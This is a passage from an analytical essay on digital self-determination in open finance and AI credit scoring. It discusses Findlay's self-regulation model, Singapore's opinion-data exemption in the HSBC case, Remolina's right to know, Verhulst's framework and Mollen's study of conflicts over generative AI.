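In Leila's case, the bank and the lender manage the register, write the logs and confirm their own good conduct, although they are the parties whose conduct most needs checking. If the lender secretly sold her records to an advertiser and left the advertiser off the register, the paperwork would look complete and Leila would not know there was anything to object to.

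Findlay's answer is *enforced self-regulation*, in which participants make the rules and the state monitors them and steps in if necessary. In the action plan, he called state oversight one of two outside supports that seem important wherever people practise DSD. Yet Arunachalam reports him saying at the Lausanne conference that DSD does not depend on outside regulators intervening. The action plan is more convincing, because Leila has little power to make the lender obey rules it wants to break.

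State oversight will still fail if the regulator reads only the lender's own log. The regulator also needs evidence that the lender does not control. The bank's technical records could provide some, since they can show which companies requested data through its interface, and the regulator could compare them with the register. But they would not reveal a later sale from the lender's own copy. To find such a sale, the regulator would need the power to inspect the lender's systems and contracts. It would also need penalties large enough to make secret sales unprofitable, but Findlay specified neither the power nor the penalties.

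At the studio's first workshop, participants also noted that even state mediation could make citizens suspicious. At the second, they pointed out that some newer financial companies fall outside regulation in some jurisdictions. If Leila's lender were one of them, there might be no regulator to step in.

An independent operator would make the state's job easier. UVEK and EDA wanted the bodies that run a data space and set its rules not to depend one-sidedly on any participant, and they suggested advisory boards to represent individuals and small businesses. The network's proposal to put data stewards inside financial institutions is weaker, because a bank would employ the person who checks it. Findlay's plan would also allow an outside steward whom customers help choose and can dismiss, which would be better.

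The other outside support Findlay called for is a market where existing power imbalances do not prevent vulnerable people from benefiting. This comes close to assuming that the problem is already solved, since those imbalances are a large part of why people need DSD. Zhang was more cautious in Lausanne, saying that DSD might not correct market imbalances but would make data relationships more sustainable.

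### Do the benefits outweigh the costs?

Registers, logs and named contacts take staff time. If a bank employee spent 20 minutes informing each customer, at 60 francs an hour, informing 100,000 customers would cost the bank two million francs, not including software or stewards.

Findlay claimed that freer access would more than make up for such costs, relying on his comparison with compulsory patent licensing. The comparison is partly convincing, because the bank still has Leila's records after the lender receives a copy, just as a patent holder can still use an invention after others gain access to it. In both cases, more companies can use something valuable, which may increase competition.

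But the comparison leaves out the data subject. A second company can make a patented drug without exposing anyone's private life, whereas sharing Leila's records with a second company adds another place from which they could leak. Any estimate of the benefits of sharing has to subtract that risk.

Even if the total benefit exceeds the total cost, the bank may lose money and refuse to take part, because it pays for its staff's time while the lender gains a customer and Leila gets her van. UVEK and EDA reported that established financial companies were reluctant to pass customer data to potential competitors. The Bern University of Applied Sciences (BFH, 2025) concluded that incentives often matter more than trustworthiness alone in persuading private companies to join data-sharing arrangements.

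One solution is to pay the bank. UVEK and EDA mentioned compensating companies that supply data, though they noted that such schemes are controversial, especially those that pay individuals. Another solution is to require banks by law to share data when a customer asks. Compulsory licensing is much closer to this second solution, so Findlay's comparison is a better argument for a legal duty to share data than for the voluntary arrangement he proposed.

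## Application to AI systems and reception by others

### What a bank may keep secret

A woman who applies for a credit card tells the bank her income and occupation, and the bank's software uses these details to predict whether she will repay. The prediction is *inferred data*, which an algorithm derives about a person rather than the person supplying it. Supporters of digital self-determination (DSD) have to decide whether a say over one's data includes a say over what an AI system infers from it.

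Participants in the second workshop of the open finance studio thought people should be able to see, update and move their data, and consent to AI processing of it. They left open whether people should have the same powers over inferences. Singapore's Personal Data Protection Act allows companies to withhold "opinion data", though Zhang mistakenly attributed this exemption to the European Union's GDPR in her summary.

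Singapore's *Personal Data Protection Act 2012* (Singapore Statutes Online, 2012) generally lets people see the personal data that an organisation holds about them, but the organisation may withhold "opinion data kept solely for an evaluative purpose". Evaluative purposes include decisions about jobs, school and university places, insurance and contracts.

Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission applied the exemption to an algorithm in *HSBC Bank (Singapore) Limited* (2021). HSBC had rejected a man's credit card application in 2018, and he asked for the bank's internal report on him. The bank sent it with five fields blacked out. Its algorithm had generated four of them from his application form and data supplied by third parties, such as other banks.

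The regulator held that the hidden fields were the man's personal data, even though an algorithm had produced most of them. But it also held that they were opinions, because HSBC had done more than copy data or perform simple arithmetic, and had used them to decide whether to offer him a contract. HSBC could therefore keep them secret, and he had no right to correct them.

The reasoning separates the data used in a decision from how the decision is made. An applicant who can check that the bank has his income right still cannot find out that its algorithm rated his occupation as risky.

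HSBC also argued that disclosure would reveal confidential business information and cost too much. The regulator, who had seen the full report, did not think the hidden fields would let anyone work out HSBC's confidential methods. He also found no evidence for the claim about cost, but the law still protected the bank's secrecy.

A 2020 amendment added rules on *derived personal data*, which an organisation produces from other personal data. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Singapore’s Personal Data Protection Act Shifts Away From a Consent-Centric Framework*, people cannot demand corrections to this data, and companies need not transfer it when a customer moves to another provider. The results of simple calculations, such as averages, do not count as derived data. The table shows roughly what a person can do with three kinds of data.

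| Data | See it | Correct it | Have it moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| The income she entered on a form | Yes | Yes | Yes, under the portability duty |
| A shop's guess that she has a new baby | Usually | No | No |
| A bank's assessment of her loan application | Not if the bank objects | No | No |

The amendment also introduced the portability duty, which had not yet taken effect when PwC described it in an undated overview of Singapore's law.

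### Why consent does not control an inference

The Act's definition of derived data includes data that an organisation works out from information about "another individual". Credit models depend on such information. A lender trains its model on past borrowers and may find that those who recently changed jobs missed more payments. When a new applicant gives her job history, the model's prediction about her is based largely on those borrowers' behaviour.

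Consenting to AI processing gives a loan applicant only limited control. She may not get the loan if she refuses. If she agrees and later withdraws her data, the lender can still apply the pattern it learned from everyone else when she next applies. To influence the result, she would need a say in which inferences the lender draws and how it uses them.

Findlay's view of data as relational supports giving a loan applicant a say over her credit score, but not sole control. The score is about her, but it also depends on past borrowers' records and the lender's work. The lender has a legitimate interest in judging whether she can repay, even if she would prefer not to be assessed.

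It is also hard to tell when an inference is wrong. Suppose the model gives each of 100 applicants a 12% chance of default. If it is accurate, about 12 will default and 88 will repay. An applicant who repays her loan has therefore not proved that her score was wrong. She could show that the lender entered her income incorrectly, or argue that it should not have considered her social media posts. To show that the model treats women unfairly, she would need results for many other applicants.

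### Remolina's right to know

Remolina's 2022 working paper, "The Role of Financial Regulators in the Governance of Algorithmic Credit Scoring", links credit scoring to DSD. In the abstract, reprinted in the Consumer Law & Policy Blog's *Remolina paper on the role of financial regulators*, she proposes a right to know an algorithm's outcomes, "including opinion data and inferences, to promote digital self-determination". This right would let borrowers verify and challenge a lender's decision. It would have given HSBC's applicant the fields that the bank blacked out.

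Findlay avoided the language of rights and hoped that participants would negotiate, while Remolina proposes a new right and expects financial regulators to do much to implement it.

The right to know is one of five proposals, and the others deal with problems it cannot solve. Some regulators try to prevent discrimination by barring lenders from using information such as gender or race. Remolina tested this approach on 17,000 observations about loan applicants, according to SMU City Perspectives' *Financial regulation in the age of AI* (2022). Controlling the inputs did not prevent unfair discrimination, because other variables reflected the excluded ones. For example, a model that is not given an applicant's gender may still infer it from her occupation and shopping.

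An applicant who sees only her own score cannot tell whether a lender's model discriminates, so Remolina wants lenders to test their models' results regularly and correct any discrimination they find.

If a lender rejects everyone with a low score, it never learns which of them would have repaid, so its data about people with little credit history stays poor. Remolina proposes supervised experiments in which lenders approve loans to some people with relatively low scores. Regulators and lenders could both learn from the results, according to The Regulatory Review's *A New Approach to Regulating Credit-Scoring AI* (2022). But some of the borrowers will probably default, so the regulator should limit the debts and penalties they could face.

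Her remaining proposals are to hold new digital lenders to the same standards as banks and to encourage data sharing through open finance under a financial regulator's control. The first also matters for the right to know, because a borrower gains little from a right against banks if she gets her loans from an app that the regulator does not supervise.

SMU City Perspectives ends its account of Remolina's work with a broader version of digital self-determination, in which consumers decide what type of data companies use and "who they are in the digital space". This goes too far for credit scoring, because a borrower who had missed six payments would leave them out, and lenders would then charge reliable borrowers more to cover the risk. Remolina's right to know is easier to defend because it lets people contest a lender's judgement but not determine it.

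### The case for emerging economies

Digital lending is also growing in countries where many people have never had a bank loan. Zhang, Ong and Findlay's chapter in the 2023 Elgar companion presents DSD as an "alternative paradigm for emerging economies". The companion, which Findlay co-edited, is about technology-dependent societies that are otherwise "recipient economies" in the digital transformation. The attraction of DSD for such countries is that local people could influence how companies use their data even when the technology comes from abroad.

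At the second studio workshop, Zhang said that about 40% of people in the Asia-Pacific region had access to finance. Participants hoped that DSD could help extend that access, but warned that some existing schemes leave "included" people without financial stability. Remolina similarly worries that loans that are easy to get but hard to repay can trap people in a cycle of borrowing.

Findlay's version of DSD relies on state oversight, which a government with few inspectors may be unable to provide, especially if the lender has its servers and managers in another country. The people who most need a say over their data may therefore live where DSD is hardest to enforce. Regional cooperation between regulators might help, since several small countries could investigate a lender together.

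### Verhulst's version, with rights and enforcement

The most developed alternative to Findlay's account is in Verhulst's April 2023 article. He defines digital self-determination as the principle of "respecting, embedding, and enforcing" the agency, rights, interests, preferences and expectations of individuals and groups. In his account, the principle applies at every stage from data collection to use and should benefit everyone involved.

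Verhulst's definition is more demanding than Findlay's minimum of telling people where their data is. A bank that told its customers this but ignored their complaints would not meet Verhulst's definition, because it would not be enforcing their rights or respecting their preferences.

The requirement that everyone should benefit causes a problem because some companies profit from uses of data that their customers would stop if they could. Either the customers' rights must be limited or the company must lose profit, and the definition does not specify which. Rights can protect people only if they sometimes apply even when the other side does not benefit.

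Verhulst sorts the practical measures into processes, people and organisations, policies, and technologies. One of the processes is a data assembly, in which members of the public, officials and people who work with data discuss the conditions for reusing it. The GovLab started one in New York City in 2020. For credit scoring, an assembly could consider whether lenders should use social media posts at all. That would be more practical than having each borrower negotiate separately, though the assembly's conclusions would matter only if lenders had to follow or respond to them.

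Verhulst also suggests *data intermediaries*, which would arrange data sharing between the parties and help balance their bargaining power. He recognises that intermediaries can become powerful themselves, and later in the article he argues that DSD reduces the need for dominant ones. But few customers have time to negotiate with every company that holds their data. They will probably need someone to do it for them, so rules that keep intermediaries neutral are more realistic than doing without them.

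### From data to the design of AI systems

Two papers extend Verhulst's version. Marcucci and Verhulst, in *Situating Digital Self-Determination (DSD)*, compare DSD with consent, ownership and sovereignty, and with approaches based on risk, compliance, general principles or justice. They argue that DSD's distinctive contribution is to let individuals and communities keep shaping how others use data about them. A risk-based law might require a lender to test its credit model before using it. Under DSD, borrowers would also help decide what the tests measure and be able to reopen the question later.

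The difference is clearest for risk and compliance rules, which a company can often satisfy without talking to the people affected. It is less clear for approaches based on justice, whose advocates often demand participation too.

The second paper, Marcucci and Verhulst's *Advancing Agency*, applies DSD directly to AI. They start from *agency asymmetry*, meaning that individuals and communities systematically lack a meaningful role in shaping the data and AI systems behind decisions about their lives. Using the same four categories as Verhulst's earlier article, they propose measures for the whole life of an AI system, such as data stewardship, public participation in audits, and more inclusive policymaking.

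In a credit-scoring system, such measures could work as follows:

- During design, representatives of borrowers help to decide what the model should predict and which kinds of data are off limits.
- Before training, a data steward checks whether the lender may reuse past customers' records for this purpose.
- Before launch, borrowers and outside experts examine the results for different groups.
- Once the model is in use, applicants can see and challenge their scores, and the lender uses the complaints to decide when to revise it.

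Much of this could happen before anyone applies for a loan. That is an advantage over a right to see one's score, which can be used only after the lender has chosen its data and built its model.

Marcucci and Verhulst connect agency asymmetry with many harms, from opaque algorithms and marginalisation to ecological damage. Participation will help with some of these more than others. Borrowers can tell a lender that its explanations are confusing, but their feedback will not make a complex model easier for engineers to interpret. Users might also prefer a faster AI system that consumes more electricity, so the people who live near its data centre would need a say too, even if the system uses no data about them.

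### Generative AI and its infrastructure

*Struggling with generative AI* (Mollen, 2025) examines these wider effects. Anne Mollen, a communication researcher at the University of Münster, uses "digital self-determination" as a concept for studying conflicts over AI, not as a programme for companies to follow. She looks at the many parties involved, how their conflict develops over time and the particular place where it happens.

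She discusses four sources of conflict: training data, accountability for what AI systems produce, the market power of a few companies, and social and environmental justice. Newspapers, artists and record companies have sued AI developers for using their work without permission. Noyb, an Austrian privacy group, complained to 11 European data protection authorities about Meta's use of personal data to train AI. Workers who label data have demanded better pay and psychological support, and communities in dry regions have opposed data centres that need large amounts of water.

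Mollen argues that most of these conflicts are about what happens beyond the user's screen. A user can decide not to tell a chatbot about her illness, but by then its developer has already chosen the training data, hired the workers and bought the computing power. Researchers therefore need to study the infrastructure behind the chatbot, in places such as courtrooms, developers' offices and data centre sites.

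Her examples also show a limit of Findlay's approach. While a bank can list most of the people with an interest in one customer's records, a company that trains a model on text from millions of websites cannot realistically list, inform and negotiate with everyone who wrote or appears in it. Collective representation is more practical, and the record companies and noyb show how it can work. Copyright and data protection law give them rights to enforce, so they do not depend on the AI companies' willingness to talk. This supports including rights, as Remolina and Verhulst do, although Findlay would rather avoid them.

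Mollen's concept also covers more than DSD in Findlay's sense. A village that loses water to a data centre has a strong claim to take part in the decision, but that claim is about water rather than data. If DSD covered every choice a digital company makes, it would lose its focus on data and become a general argument for democratic control of technology.

### Citations, endorsements and independent readers

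Mollen's article cites nothing by Remolina, Findlay or Verhulst. It shows that other researchers find the term useful, but it is not evidence that the Singapore work influenced them. The International Network on Digital Self-Determination nevertheless lists the article among its resources, next to the papers by Marcucci and Verhulst.

Verhulst cites the 2021 paper by Remolina and Findlay and draws mainly on its philosophy. The citation is not an endorsement of Findlay's later plan for self-regulation, and Verhulst's warning about weak enforcement is closer to a criticism of that plan.

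The public page for Remolina and Findlay's paper shows 1,026 downloads and 4,444 abstract views. Singapore Management University reports 24,604 downloads for all of Remolina's papers on the same site as of January 2026. The paper's total is respectable for a theoretical work, but downloads don't measure agreement. They can include people who read only one page and students who had to read the paper for a course.

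The praise for Findlay's 2023 book with Seah and Wong comes from people close to the project. In its announcement, the International Network for Digital Self-Determination quotes Urs Gasser of the Technical University of Munich (TUM), who calls the book a "compelling reframing" of how technology relates to regulation, and Verhulst, who calls it a "must-read". The network's founding members include a group at TUM and The GovLab, which Verhulst co-founded, and Findlay is a visiting professor at TUM. Their praise is therefore weak evidence of what scholars outside the network think of the book.

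Since 2022, Remolina has been on the editorial board of *Data & Policy*, the journal that published Verhulst's article. Her membership does not show that she had any part in accepting it.

In *A Roadmap for Digital Self-Determination in Data Spaces*, Verhulst, Zable and colleagues (2026) make the more telling criticism, from inside the network, that DSD in Switzerland "has remained largely conceptual". They reuse Verhulst's definition and offer practical tools, including a model data-sharing agreement and ways to test whether an arrangement still works as circumstances change. Swiss officials gave them regular feedback, so the roadmap is a sign of continued government interest, but not of independent support.

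A summary of Remolina's credit-scoring paper in The Regulatory Review, a University of Pennsylvania publication outside the network, covers her main proposals, including the right to know an algorithm's results, but does not mention DSD. The omission suggests that her proposals make sense without the concept. A legislator could give borrowers a right to see their scores because secret scores are unfair, without mentioning DSD in the law.
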